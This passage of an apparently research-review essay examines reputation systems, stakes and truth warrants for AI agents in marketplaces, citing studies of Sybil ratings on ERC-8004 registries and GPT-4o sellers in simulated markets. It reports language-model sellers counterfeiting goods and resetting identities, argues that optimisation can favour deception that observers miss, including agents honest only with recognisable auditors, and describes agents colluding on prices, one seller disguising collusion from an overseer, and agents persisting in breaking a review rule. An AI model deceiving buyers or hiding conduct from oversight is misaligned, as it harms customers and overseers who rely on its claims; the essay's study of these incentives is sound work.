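Gatta and colleagues also calculate the stake that would make stealing unprofitable within a single period. If the agent spends nothing on quality, honest work earns fv minus the cost of the stake. Setting this equal to the profit from theft gives a threshold of

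κS = (θ − f − κR/v)/(1 − a).

With the same figures, a volume of 1 and a capital cost of 0.05, the required stake is (0.8 − 0.1 − 0.2)/0.95, or about 53% of the volume. At that stake, theft and honest work each earn about 0.074. An agent with less business needs a smaller stake because the restart cost is larger relative to what it could steal.

| Volume entrusted to the agent | Stake needed, as a share of volume |
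|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 0.75 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 32% |
| 0.25 | None |

This threshold compares only what the agent earns in the current period. An agent that steals usually also loses future business, so a smaller stake is often enough. If reputation changes very slowly and the discount factor is 0.8, a stake of about 14% deters theft at a volume of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent needs no stake.

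The required stake would be about 53%, the single-period figure, if the agent could rebuild its old reputation immediately, since it would then lose no future business by stealing. The easier an identity is to replace, the closer the required stake gets to 53%. It could be slightly higher than that, because an honest agent also has to pay for the good service that maintains its reputation.

In the simulations, the agent could steal 70% of the volume and earned a 6% fee. A restart cost 0.05 and left both parts of its reputation at 0.01. The researchers calculated the share of possible reputations at which the agent would steal. Larger stakes and higher discount factors generally reduced this share. When reputation changed by 0.1% of the gap in each period, temptation rose with reputation if there was no stake, and a large enough stake eliminated theft. The formulas for slow change matched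 these simulations closely but were less accurate when reputations changed faster. With faster changes, temptation rose with reputation in some parts of the range and fell in others.

In the simulation, forcing an offender to start again under a new identity generally deterred theft better than letting it keep its old name with a worse rating. An offender that kept its name lost only part of its rating and none of its maturity, whereas a new identity had almost nothing, so whitewashing left the offender worse off instead of letting it escape punishment. The model fixes in advance whether an offender keeps its name, but a real operator would choose whichever option was better for it. A platform therefore can't make the punishment for keeping an old name much worse than starting again.

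A larger stake can also make theft more tempting to an agent that already handles a lot of business, if tying up money is expensive enough. In the limiting case where reputation doesn't change during honest work, this added temptation never makes an honest agent steal as long as honest work remains profitable. Gatta and colleagues leave open what happens if the stake costs more than the fee. They also show that raising the stake never leads an agent that always works honestly to spend more on quality, and may lead it to spend less. They therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft.

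### A public registry for agents

Gatta and colleagues apply their theory to agents that trade through blockchains, shared ledgers that many computers maintain without a central operator. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* proposes three public registries for such agents.

The identity registry gives each agent a number and a token, linked to a file that describes the agent and lists the addresses where other programs can reach it. The owner can transfer the token to somebody else, so people can trade agents on existing marketplaces, and an agent's ratings move with the token. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) instead identified an agent by a web domain and a blockchain address.

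The reputation registry stores clients' feedback, with optional labels and links to evidence such as a proof of payment. Through the validation registry, an agent can ask an independent checker to confirm its work, for instance by rerunning the job. The registry records the checker's answer as a number from 0 to 100.

The token gives an agent what Gatta and colleagues call a protocol identity, a lasting name on the ledger, but not an economic identity, which would link the agent to a person or firm that would suffer if it misbehaved. An operator can abandon one token and register another.

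According to the standard's text, Sybil attacks remain possible. In that version, an agent had to sign a permission before a client could rate it. The feedback function in Quicknode's developer documentation, updated in May 2026, no longer takes that permission. The permission would have kept out false complaints from strangers, but a dishonest agent could have blocked ratings by refusing to sign. It also wouldn't have stopped an owner from authorizing fake customers.

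### What the registries contain

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and feedback record on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May.

| Measure | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
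| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of adding a record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as possible Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback if flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the registered agents are placeholders, and hardly any of the feedback includes evidence that the reviewer dealt with the agent. Reviewers might have paid for a service without attaching proof, so Xiong and colleagues looked for payments separately. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had sent any payment of the type required by one widely used agent payment protocol. The validation registry might have supplied better evidence, but nobody had deployed it on these blockchains.

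The contracts forbid owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can evade this rule by opening a second account. On each blockchain, one top rating was enough to raise the median agent's average above 90, counting only ratings that appeared to use a scale of 0 to 100. The contracts also accept numbers far outside that scale. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

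The Sybil figures are less certain than the others. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts were first funded from a common source. This doesn't prove that one party controlled the accounts, since two strangers could have bought their first coins from the same exchange. But the largest groups behaved like automated campaigns, moving from agent to agent and reusing the same scores and labels.

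Among agents that also had other feedback, the flagged feedback raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of the accounts that left the flagged feedback may have been attacking agents, or just producing ratings in bulk.

So far, there has been little money to steal. On Base, the median agent in the payment data had received $0.70, and the average was $16.74. Faking a rating still cost far less than that, but the study does not establish that anybody lost money by trusting a fake one. The system is young, and these findings don't show how buyers would use the scores if more valuable business depended on them.

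### Tying agents to accountable owners

The simplest defence is to charge for each identity. Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter rich players may exclude poor ones. In their example, 10% of players leave after each round, and money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. A player gains 1 by defecting, so the fee would have to be about 111 to deter the rich. A poor player can expect to earn no more than about 10 over its whole time in the game, so it would never join. Sharing the fees among the players would return some of the money but also encourage players to stay just to collect payments, and those who left early would still lose out.

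Their alternative is an identifier that each person can obtain only once in a given community. The applicant picks a new name, encrypts it and sends it to an intermediary in a request signed with their real identity. The intermediary confirms that this person hasn't applied before and signs the encrypted name without being able to read it. The applicant then removes the encryption, and the signature remains valid. Other members can see that the name is genuine, but neither they nor the intermediary can tell whose it is.

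People could still join under ordinary names, but others would have good reason to distrust them, so anyone who wanted to be trusted would choose the once-only name. Newcomers who did so would no longer need to pay dues. The intermediary might still guess who was behind a name if it appeared right after a person's request, so Friedman and Resnick advise waiting a random time before using the name.

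Ford and Strauss likewise argue that disposable identities, rather than anonymity, undermine accountability. They propose "pseudonym parties", where people meet in person and each receives one online identity. This requires no official documents, but it excludes anyone who can't attend.

A rule of one identity per person doesn't fit AI agents well. An honest firm may run hundreds of agents, and a dishonest firm could use its employees' identities to register extra ones. A marketplace could instead allow any number of agents but link them all to their owner's record, so that a lie by one would affect the reputation of the rest. These links would also show competitors which agents belonged to the same firm, and they could connect a person's shopping agent with the agent that handles their medical appointments.

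Separate identifiers for each marketplace would protect privacy better, but a cheat could then move to another marketplace and start again with a clean record. Victims also have nobody to sue if they know only a pseudonym. An operator planning one last theft before leaving won't care about its record, so deterring it may require a legal name that a court can uncover.

Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of each owner rather than each account. A registry could group reviewers by funding source or verified identity, then cap the combined weight of each group's reviews. Grouping by funding doesn't require identity documents, but it could restrict unrelated reviewers who share a funding source.

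*AgentValve* (2026) describes a design that limits Sybil identities by using links of trust between agents. A dishonest party can create many identities, but together they can draw only on the trust that honest agents have extended to its part of the network. The design doesn't require official identities, but an honest newcomer that nobody knows would probably have trouble getting started.

Another proposal, *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, would let an owner link an agent's registrations on several blockchains to one main account. Penalties would stay on that account even if the owner later removed the link, while good ratings would count only as long as the link remained. An owner therefore couldn't shed a penalty by unlinking the agent and linking it again, but could still escape it by opening a new main account, unless something else tied both accounts to the same person.

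## Deposits and escrow alongside reputation

An operator that abandons a bad record can still lose money it has already deposited. A truth warrant is a deposit that backs one particular claim. Suppose the car seller says the gearbox is sound and puts 14 in escrow, where a third party holds it for an agreed period. During that time, the buyer can pay a small fee to challenge the claim, and a judge then examines the car. If the claim was false, the buyer receives the deposit. Otherwise, the seller gets it back.

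The penalty under a warrant is as large in the last sale as in the first, unlike the threat of losing later sales. If buyers successfully challenge half of all lies, a deposit of 14 gives a lying car seller an expected loss of 7, which offsets the 7 it gains by lying, even if the seller plans to close tomorrow. The deposit has to stay locked until the buyer has had time to discover the fault.

A market can also use deposits when reputation alone is too weak to deter lying. Suppose that in an unusual sale, deception pays the car seller 20 and the expected loss of later trade is only 13.5. If buyers detect half of all lies, a deposit of 13 would deter the seller.

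A warrant works only for claims that somebody can check, such as "the gearbox has no faults" but not "a pleasure to drive." A platform that never learns the truth may have to rely on complaints, as the penalty in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* does.

Sellers on human marketplaces seem to behave worse before they leave. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* cites a 2010 study of eBay sellers by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu, which found that negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left. This fits exit cheating, but the bad feedback could also have caused the exits, since a seller whose ratings have already collapsed has less to protect and more reason to quit.

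### A simulated market with warrants

The same paper introduces TruthMarketTwin, a simulated market in which ten sellers and ten buyers trade for ten rounds. All are agents running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Sellers choose whether to make high-quality or low-quality products and how to advertise them. Buyers see the advertised quality, the price and the seller's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They learn the true quality after paying.

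The simulator fixes the price at $8 for a product advertised as high quality and $3 for one advertised as low quality. A high-quality product costs $4 to make and is worth $12 to a buyer, while a low-quality one costs $2 and is worth $4. In half of the main runs, sellers could also attach a warrant, which required an $8 deposit for a claim of high quality. Challenging a warrant cost the buyer $1.

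| Sale | Seller earns | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, honestly advertised | 4 | 4 |
| Low quality, honestly advertised | 1 | 1 |
| Low quality advertised as high, no successful challenge | 6 | −4 |
| Low quality advertised as high, successful challenge | −2 | 3 |

The researchers call the misrepresented products counterfeits. In five runs with ratings alone, sellers sold an average of 45.8 counterfeits per run, about 13% of all sales. In five runs with both ratings and warrants, they averaged 14.0, or 3%. Sales of genuine high-quality products rose from 216 to 365, sellers' total profit from 1,234 to 1,625, and buyers' total gain from 776 to 1,485. The number of genuine high-quality products also held up in the final rounds, when reputation should matter least.

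Five runs is a small sample, and counterfeit sales varied widely across them, with a standard deviation of 21.5 under ratings alone. But the drop is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

In a market with only ratings, the researchers also asked every seller in every round what it would do in five situations, each with one exploitative answer and one cautious or honest answer.

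| Situation | Chose the exploitative answer |
|---|---|
| This is the final round | 100% |
| Bad ratings have piled up, and the seller can start again with a clean record | 63% |
| The market has just opened and buyers can't see any history | 43% |
| Cutting prices would build a reputation quickly | 23% |
| Ratings appear only after a delay | 16% |

These answers are self-reports, and the wording of the questions may have influenced them. The question about starting again described every seller as having a history of fraud, whether or not it had one. The question about prices described something sellers couldn't do in this market. In the final-round question, sellers read that the market would close and their reputation would be deleted, then answered whether they would switch to low quality "to maximize" their profit. Sellers' actions do support some of the answers. Sellers reset their records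 10.6 times per run, and 26% of the products they listed were counterfeits.

### How many lies buyers must challenge

Let p be the chance that a buyer successfully challenges a counterfeit sold with a warrant. The seller earns 6 from the sale and loses the $8 deposit with probability p, so it expects 6 − 8p. An honest high-quality sale earns 4. Lying is therefore worse than honest high-quality selling when

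6 − 8p < 4, or p > 1/4.

The paper reaches the same threshold by dividing the $2 that a seller saves by making a low-quality product by the $8 deposit. (For lying to lose money outright, buyers would have to challenge more than three quarters of counterfeits.)

But the threshold compares one product with another, while each seller had a production budget of $18 per round, enough for nine counterfeits or for four high-quality products and one low-quality one. Honest selling earns at most $17. Nine warranted counterfeits earn 54 − 72p dollars, where p is the share that buyers challenge, so they still earn $36 when buyers challenge a quarter of them. Honesty pays better only if buyers challenge more than about 51%. A platform that based its deposits on the profit from a single item could easily set them too low to deter sellers that can make more items by cheating.

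Both thresholds assume that the liar attaches a warrant, but warrants are voluntary. A counterfeit without one earns 6 as long as somebody buys it. Warrants therefore deter a calculating seller only if buyers reject claims of high quality that come without one. If they do, an honest seller has good reason to attach a warrant, because it gets the deposit back, and a liar cannot profit from claiming high quality. The paper proves that this is an equilibrium when buyers choose sensibly and challenge every false claim. The warrant gives buyers a reason to believe a claim they could not otherwise trust, because only a liar expects to lose the deposit.

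### Why the simulated sellers lied less

The buyers in TruthMarketTwin had plenty of money and bought every product on sale in every experiment. Bad ratings therefore never reduced a seller's sales, so the runs with ratings alone tested a reputation system without consequences. The sellers may still have acted as if ratings affected sales, since their prompt said that a higher rating might attract more buyers and that some products might not sell.

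The fall in counterfeits also doesn't seem to come from sellers losing deposits. In the runs with warrants, the 14 counterfeits brought in an average profit of 84, or exactly 6 each, and the figures for buyers include no compensation. So by the paper's figures, no seller forfeited a deposit in those runs. Sellers must have either left their counterfeits unwarranted or gone unchallenged.

The prompt is a more likely cause. It explained the warrant, listed the penalty for a false claim and told sellers that they would keep all their profits if they advertised honestly. GPT-4o sellers apparently lied less in response, even though an unwarranted lie was still the most profitable choice. The researchers found that sellers' written reasoning shifted from repairing bad ratings towards product quality and truthful marketing, and take this as evidence that warrants change how agents think. But the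 agents could also have been repeating the language of their instructions. A model that calculated more carefully might have taken into account that warrants were optional.

The other experiments make the size of the effect harder to judge. In them, sellers could message each other, and the researchers started each run with bad news about rising platform fees, a price war or a loan repayment.

| Message to sellers | Counterfeits sold, ratings alone | Counterfeits sold, ratings and warrants |
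|---|---|---|
| None (main experiment) | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Loan repayment due | 9.6 | 1.0 |

Warrants made little difference under the price-war message, and the difference could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that thin profit margins weaken the advantage of honest selling. But the simulator's prices and costs never changed, so if that explains the result, the sellers were reacting only to the message.

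More puzzlingly, sellers under financial pressure lied far less than sellers under none. Communication may have made them more honest, but the experiment changed the messages and the pressure together, so their effects can't be separated. The paper is also inconsistent about whether sellers could communicate in the main experiment. In the runs where the researchers asked about intentions, which also had ratings alone, sellers listed 131.6 counterfeits per run. Counterfeit sales under ratings alone therefore ranged from about 7 to 132 per run depending on the set-up, a much larger difference than that between the markets with and without warrants.

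### Warrants with human buyers

An earlier experiment used human buyers. In *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) report that staked claims limited deceptive strategies in a market with 250 human participants and about 5,000 rounds of advertised sales. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, which shares an author with that study, describes its sellers as language models that advertised deceptively when only ratings restrained them and cheated less when warrants were available.

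A working paper by the same team, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), gives detailed results from a market with the same number of people and 5,208 rounds, but its sellers were scripted programs. One always told the truth, another always cheated, and a third was honest until the last round. Half the participants bought in a market with ratings alone, and the other half in one with ratings and warrants. In each of seven rounds, a buyer saw seven products and could buy up to three. A program with full information judged every challenge correctly.

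The table gives the paper's regression estimates, with sales for a seller whose net rating is zero.

| Measure | Ratings only | Warrants available, product has none | Warrants available, product has one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold per round | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Round of first sale | 5.1 | 6.6 | 3.2 |

People clearly preferred warranted products, even at a price of 12 instead of 10. The theory requires buyers to have this preference, but the GPT-4o buyers did not show it. New sellers benefited too, because a warrant can reassure buyers who have no ratings to go on.

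The paper's claim that warrants are nearly twice as effective as ratings is less convincing. It compares the effect of having a warrant, 0.31 units, with the effect of one additional unit of net rating, 0.16. By these estimates, two additional units of net rating would have about the same effect as a warrant. The 0.31 is also the gap between warranted and unwarranted products in the same market. Compared with products in the ratings-only market, warranted products sold about 0.12 units more, and unwarranted ones sold half as much.

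Total sales were 11.4% lower with warrants, and buyers were worse off. The researchers blame their design, which raised the price of warranted products by 20% without giving buyers more money. Some buyers also lost money by challenging true claims in the hope of winning the deposit. The working paper reports that false claims became less common but notes that this result still needs statistical testing.

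Scripts controlled the sellers, so this version can't show whether a warrant would lead a seller to choose honesty. It does show how people buy when warrants are available, and TruthMarketTwin shows how language models sell. If *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* describes the conference study correctly, that study comes closest to testing both together, but the study's published abstract gives no figures for how much deception fell.

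### Buyer protection on eBay

Evidence from eBay suggests that a guarantee can improve sellers' conduct. *Reputation and Regulations* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2016) examines what happened when eBay added buyer protection to a system that already gave badges to reputable sellers. Sellers' quality rose and more low-quality sellers left the site. The premium buyers paid to sellers with badges fell, as one would expect if protection made a seller's record less important to them. The researchers estimate that total welfare rose by 2.9%.

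Buyer protection differs from a truth warrant because it covers a whole purchase and doesn't require the seller to deposit money on a claim. It is closer to the liability rule in Erlei and Meub's repair markets, which guaranteed customers a working solution. If a platform refunds buyers out of its own funds, they have less reason to check a seller's record. A seller about to leave can also keep what it gained by lying, whereas a deposit takes the money from the seller.

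Barach, Golden and Horton found that buyers preferred sellers whom a platform had guaranteed because they took the guarantee as a sign of quality, not because it reduced their financial risk. Recommending the same sellers without a guarantee worked equally well. If buyers treat a warrant badge the same way, a liar could gain a good deal of trust with a deposit too small to deter lying. Platforms should therefore set a minimum deposit, or at least show the size of each deposit beside the badge.

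### What deposits cost honest sellers

An honest seller gets its deposit back but can't use the money in the meantime. Suppose the car seller makes one sale a day, each with a deposit of 14, and buyers have 30 days to challenge. The seller then has to keep 420 in escrow to earn 90 a month.

If deposits in TruthMarketTwin came out of each seller's $18 budget, they could make honest high-quality selling less profitable than honest low-quality selling. One warranted high-quality product would use $12, leaving enough for three low-quality ones, and the seller would earn $7. The seller could earn $9 by making nine low-quality products and advertising them honestly. The paper doesn't make clear whether deposits came out of the budget, though it acknowledges that the gains would shrink if they did. The sellers produced more than three high-quality products each per round, so they can't have paid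 deposits on most of them from that budget.

Warrants that require a deposit hurt small sellers most because they have the least spare money. In the experiment with human buyers, products without a warrant sold half as well once others could offer one. Buyers can't tell whether a seller lacks a warrant because it is lying or because it can't afford the deposit.

A platform could ask for smaller deposits from sellers with good records, since they have more future trade to lose. This would free up the sellers' money, but it would also bring back exit cheating. A well-rated seller about to leave would have only a small deposit and no future trade to lose, and the platform usually doesn't know which sale will be a seller's last.

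Companies may also refuse to offer warrants. In *Truth Seal Corp. Obituary* (Hayes-Roth, 2013), the founder of a company that sold truth guarantees explains why it closed after about two years. Every business he approached declined because it felt no competitive pressure to guarantee its claims and feared that doing so would invite unnecessary challenges. The challenge system itself seemed to work. When the company guaranteed its own claims as a demonstration, people quickly challenged the false ones to win a payout of 15 times the fee.

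### Groundless challenges and unreliable judges

A generous payout also attracts groundless challenges. In TruthMarketTwin, a challenge costs $1 and can win $8, so challenging true claims would be profitable if the judge wrongly upheld more than one in eight of those challenges. A software agent could easily file a challenge after every purchase. If every buyer did this and the judge wrongly upheld one in eight, honest high-quality sellers would lose an average of $1 per sale, a quarter of their profit.

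Raising the fee discourages groundless challenges, but it can also discourage people who really were cheated. *100% Guaranteed (Not a Guarantee)* (Harper and Bambauer, 2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Michael Gilbert to set the fee at a single-digit percentage of the deposit, subject to a minimum. For an $8 deposit, a 9% fee would be 72 cents, so groundless challenges would pay if the judge wrongly upheld more than 9% of them. With a $4 fee, they would pay only if the judge wrongly upheld at least half. But a cheated buyer would then also need at least an even chance of winning to make a challenge worthwhile, and one with weak evidence might not file one.

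The buyer can make a deposit too, as in the protocol for selling information in *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019). A buyer who proves that the information was wrong under the protocol's rules gets her deposit back and receives the sellers' deposits, minus costs. If the information was correct, she loses her deposit. This works in that protocol because the dispute is about whether the delivered information matches what the sellers submitted, which a program can verify, whereas a dispute over a gearbox needs an inspector, who can be wrong.

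Both market experiments avoided this problem by using a judge that never made mistakes. With a fallible judge, let q be the chance that an honest seller wrongly loses its deposit. In TruthMarketTwin, an honest high-quality sale then earns 4 − 8q and a warranted lie earns 6 − 8p, so honesty pays better only if

p − q > 1/4.

If honest sellers lose 10% of their deposits, buyers must successfully challenge more than 35% of lies. A larger deposit would reduce the required gap between these two rates, but honest sellers would lose more whenever the judge is wrong.

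It would also give buyers and sellers more reason to corrupt the judge. A seller facing the loss of an $8 deposit would pay up to $8 for a favourable ruling, and a dishonest buyer might pay nearly as much to win the deposit. The working paper on human buyers proposes replacing its all-knowing judge with a jury of users who vote anonymously, but a party with enough Sybil identities could fill the jury with them. The platform would have a conflict of interest as judge, because under the proposal it keeps the challenge fees and so earns more when there are more disputes.

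## Honesty or the appearance of honesty

Deposits and bad ratings deter lying only if someone can show that the agent lied. An agent that responds to these incentives might become disposed not to deceive, learn to be honest only when its lies are likely to be discovered, or get better at deceiving people without their noticing.

An agent can appear honest without being honest when no buyer can check its claims. *The Economics of Credence Goods* gives the example of electricity, since customers can't observe whether it came from a low-emission source. Suppose an agent sells power from a coal plant. If it is disposed not to deceive, it states the price correctly and admits that the power comes from coal. If it only has a policy of telling the truth when a lie would be exposed, it still states the price correctly, because customers could check it against the bill, but it calls the power low-emission.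 A skilled deceiver does the same, and also makes other lies harder to detect, for instance by overcharging only customers who never read their bills.

After a year, all three agents could have the same spotless record.

### The argument from detection

A sceptic can argue from three premises that reputation won't produce the disposition.

1. An agent's reward depends on its reputation.
2. Its reputation depends on what observers detect.
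3. Optimisation, through training or market competition, makes behaviour that earns more reward more common.

Optimisation therefore favours deception that observers don't detect. With a discount factor of 0.9 and counting later trade, an honest sale is worth 30 to the car seller, while a denial that buyers discover half the time is worth 23.5. An evasive answer, such as "the last owner never complained", would be worth 34.3 if it sold the car just as well and buyers recognised the deception only one time in ten, so training would reward the evasion even as it discouraged the denial.

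The argument is weaker if reward depends on more than reputation. In a simulator, a developer who knows the truth can penalize lies that no buyer would notice. But customers in a live market may reward something other than honesty. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* studied vehicle emission inspections in California. It found that motorists were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it, so an inspector can lose a customer by honestly failing a car.

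Reputation depends on what observers detect, but the observers don't have to be buyers, and they can check long after the sale. For example, an inspector with access to the power company's contracts could find out where the electricity came from.

Optimisation also favours undetected lies only if the agent can tell which lies will go undetected. Suppose buyers always discover lies about half of the car's features and never about the rest. If the seller can't tell which features are which, a lie costs it an average of 13.5 in later trade and gains it only 7, so it does best to be honest about everything. If it can, it does best to lie about the features nobody checks. A capable language model would often be able to tell, since it can describe roughly what a gearbox inspection involves.

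### Later checks and random audits

A market can make undetected lies riskier by checking claims later. With a discount factor of 0.9, a check that is certain to expose a single lie deters the car seller only if it comes within about twelve further sales. If the seller can keep lying in the meantime, the check must come much sooner to deter them.

Random audits avoid the wait. If an audit exposes any lie and ends the seller's trade, a seller who lies gains 7 but risks losing 27 in later trade, so auditors must check at least 26% of sales to deter lying. Auditing that many sales would be expensive. If a seller caught lying also forfeits a deposit of 43, its total loss rises to 70 and auditing 10% of sales is enough.

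The seller must not be able to recognize the auditor. Schneider (2012), in *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services*, sent a test vehicle on undercover visits to repair garages. A marketplace could do the same cheaply with software buyers that already have accurate information about a product. But if these buyers' questions or accounts look unusual, sellers would learn during training to be honest with auditors and deceive everyone else.

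Neither method works for claims that leave no evidence. For example, if a seller says it personally prefers one of two cars, an auditor may have nothing to examine.

### Whether honest habits spread

An agent trained to be honest about things buyers check, such as gearboxes, might also be honest about things nobody checks. Always telling the truth may be easier to learn than judging the risk of getting caught before each statement. Training would work against this if lies that simulated buyers can't check still brought in sales. A developer could prevent that by leaving uncheckable claims out of training or by using the simulator's record of the facts to penalize false ones.

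Some evidence shows that habits can outlast incentives, though the habit studied was breaking a rule. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of language-model agents check each other's reports on computer code. A rule required them to reject a partner's report unless they had received the complete log of its work, but the logs were too long to send. Agents earned 10 points for accepting correct work or rejecting incorrect work, so accepting usually earned points. After two episodes in which both agents accepted, Cahyono saved their history and resumed from it under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents then broke the rule.

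| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, with an unexplained 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with an audit message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

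These agents kept their habit in the text of their memory, and erasing that text ended it. The experiment doesn't show whether honesty learned through training, which changes a model's weights, would last as long or extend to new situations. It measures rule-breaking, not lying, and each figure comes from 15 saved histories per model.

A more direct test would tell an agent whether anyone will record or check its claims. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) came close to this in a simulated metals market, where five sellers and five buyers made offers over 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer. The researchers treated $90 as the competitive price and looked for attempts by sellers to coordinate on higher prices.

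In some runs, the sellers were warned that an overseer was reading their messages and that they could lose their licences for colluding. Average trade prices fell from $90.52 to $86.24, and the sellers coordinated less. One GPT-4.1 seller, evidently trying to look innocent, planned a message that would test the others' views "without signaling collusion or price fixing".

Being watched may not fully explain the fall in price, because the overseer also limited messages to five characters when it found strong evidence of collusion. This made coordination harder, though sellers still tried, with messages such as "↓". When the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission agents that didn't keep up their profit margins, oversight had almost no effect on prices, which averaged $96.16 with oversight and $96.26 without it.

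The four-arm test of self-interest described earlier varied the penalty and the note, but merchants were never told that some claims would go unrecorded. In TruthMarketTwin, sellers did learn from the final-round question that their reputations would be deleted, but the question's wording invited a dishonest answer. In a cleaner test, agents would be told at random that a claim will or will not be recorded, and nothing else would change. An agent disposed not to deceive would lie equally rarely in both cases, but so might an agent that suspected a test.

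### An adviser who hides good news

Besides failing to discourage some lies, reputation can encourage honest agents to mislead people. In *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001), an adviser hides the truth because stating it would make her look biased.

One of Morris's examples is a financial adviser and an investor. A good adviser wants what is best for the investor, while a biased one always wants him to invest more. Suppose the investment is equally likely to do well or badly, the adviser's private information is right three times in four, and the investor thinks there is a 50% chance that she is good. If good advisers tell the truth and biased ones always recommend buying, he will update his opinion of her as follows.

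| Advice | Outcome | Chance that the adviser is good |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | Investment does well | 43% |
| Buy | Investment does badly | 20% |
| Don't buy | Either | 100% |

In Morris's model, a good adviser loses standing by recommending a purchase even when she is right, because a biased adviser would recommend it more often. Advising against it proves she isn't biased, even if her advice turns out to be wrong, so she can gain trust by concealing good news. In Sobel's model, by contrast, a hostile adviser gains trust by telling the truth.

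She would do this only so that the investor will believe her later, when more may depend on her advice. Morris's formulas imply that, with these numbers, she does better by hiding good news once the later decision matters about twelve times as much as the current one. This assumes that a biased adviser cares equally about both decisions.

The investor can work this out too, so he gives less weight to advice against buying. Morris proves that if the later decision matters enough, the first advice conveys no information, which leaves both the good adviser and the investor worse off.

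Reputation still has benefits in this model, because it can lead a biased adviser to give more accurate advice and it helps the investor find out which kind of adviser he has. Which effect is larger depends on the stakes. Morris also points out that concern for reputation can support truth-telling if the adviser can later prove what information she had. An AI adviser might do this with a tamper-proof log of the documents it read, although the log wouldn't show whether the adviser had interpreted them honestly.

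### A mechanic who avoids the right repair

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows that the same concern can destroy a market. In its model, a mechanic serves one motorist after another. Each car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a bad one replaces every engine. Later motorists see which repairs the mechanic did but not what the cars needed.

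Suppose the right repair gives the motorist a payoff of 1 and the wrong one gives −2. A good mechanic has the same payoffs, and a motorist who stays away gets 0. At first, motorists think there is a 10% chance that the mechanic is bad. A bad mechanic always replaces the engine and a good one who acts honestly does so half the time, so each engine replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad.

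| Engines replaced in a row | Chance that the mechanic is bad | Motorist's expected gain if good mechanics are honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 18% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.54 |
| 3 | 47% | 0.29 |
| 4 | 64% | 0.04 |
| 5 | 78% | −0.17 |

Nobody hires the mechanic after five engine replacements in a row. The risk to an honest mechanic seems small, since the chance that five cars in a row need new engines is 1 in 32.

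Suppose a good mechanic has replaced four engines and now sees a fifth car that needs a new one. Replacing the engine earns 1 and ends the business. Doing a useless tune-up loses 2 but proves that the mechanic isn't the bad kind, since a bad one would never do it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later trade is worth 9, so the tune-up yields 7 in total. Wolitzky (2024) derives the general condition in *Lecture 10*. With these payoffs, the tune-up is worthwhile at any discount factor above 0.75.

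Motorists foresee this. After four engine replacements, a good mechanic would give every car a tune-up, which is wrong half the time and gives the motorist an average payoff of −0.5. A bad mechanic's engine replacements give the same average, so the motorist stays away from either kind. Because a fourth replacement now ends the business, a good mechanic who has replaced three engines has the same reason to avoid replacing another. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to the first motorist, so nobody ever hires the mechanic, even though the mechanic is 90% likely to be good.

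This version assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good. Without that assumption, Wolitzky explains, some trade can occur, but a good mechanic's average payoff still approaches zero as the discount factor approaches 1. More patience therefore leaves the good mechanic worse off, although it supports honesty in the car seller's case.

Neither a fuller record nor a shorter one necessarily helps. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) shows that the problem remains when later motorists also get imperfect information about how well the repairs worked. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* finds that when motorists can see only recent repairs, a long memory still damages the market, while a short one makes reputation useless.

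However, Ely and Välimäki show that the loss is avoidable if customers also have long-term objectives. Ely and colleagues identify two main conditions for the problem: customers can stay away, and every act that would attract them might look like the work of a bad agent. The second condition doesn't hold for a seller who volunteers that the gearbox is failing, since a dishonest seller would be unlikely to say so. It may well hold for an agent that recommends an expensive repair.

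Ely and colleagues also add mechanics who always do the right repair, whatever happens to their reputation. With the payoffs above, motorists will always hire if at least a third of mechanics are like this. Strategic mechanics can't provide the same assurance, because they do the wrong repair when it looks better. Morris similarly expects an adviser who values telling the truth for its own sake to be more likely to distinguish herself from a biased one. An honest disposition can therefore help customers even where reputation already gives agents a strong incentive to look honest.

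### When sellers are loyal to each other

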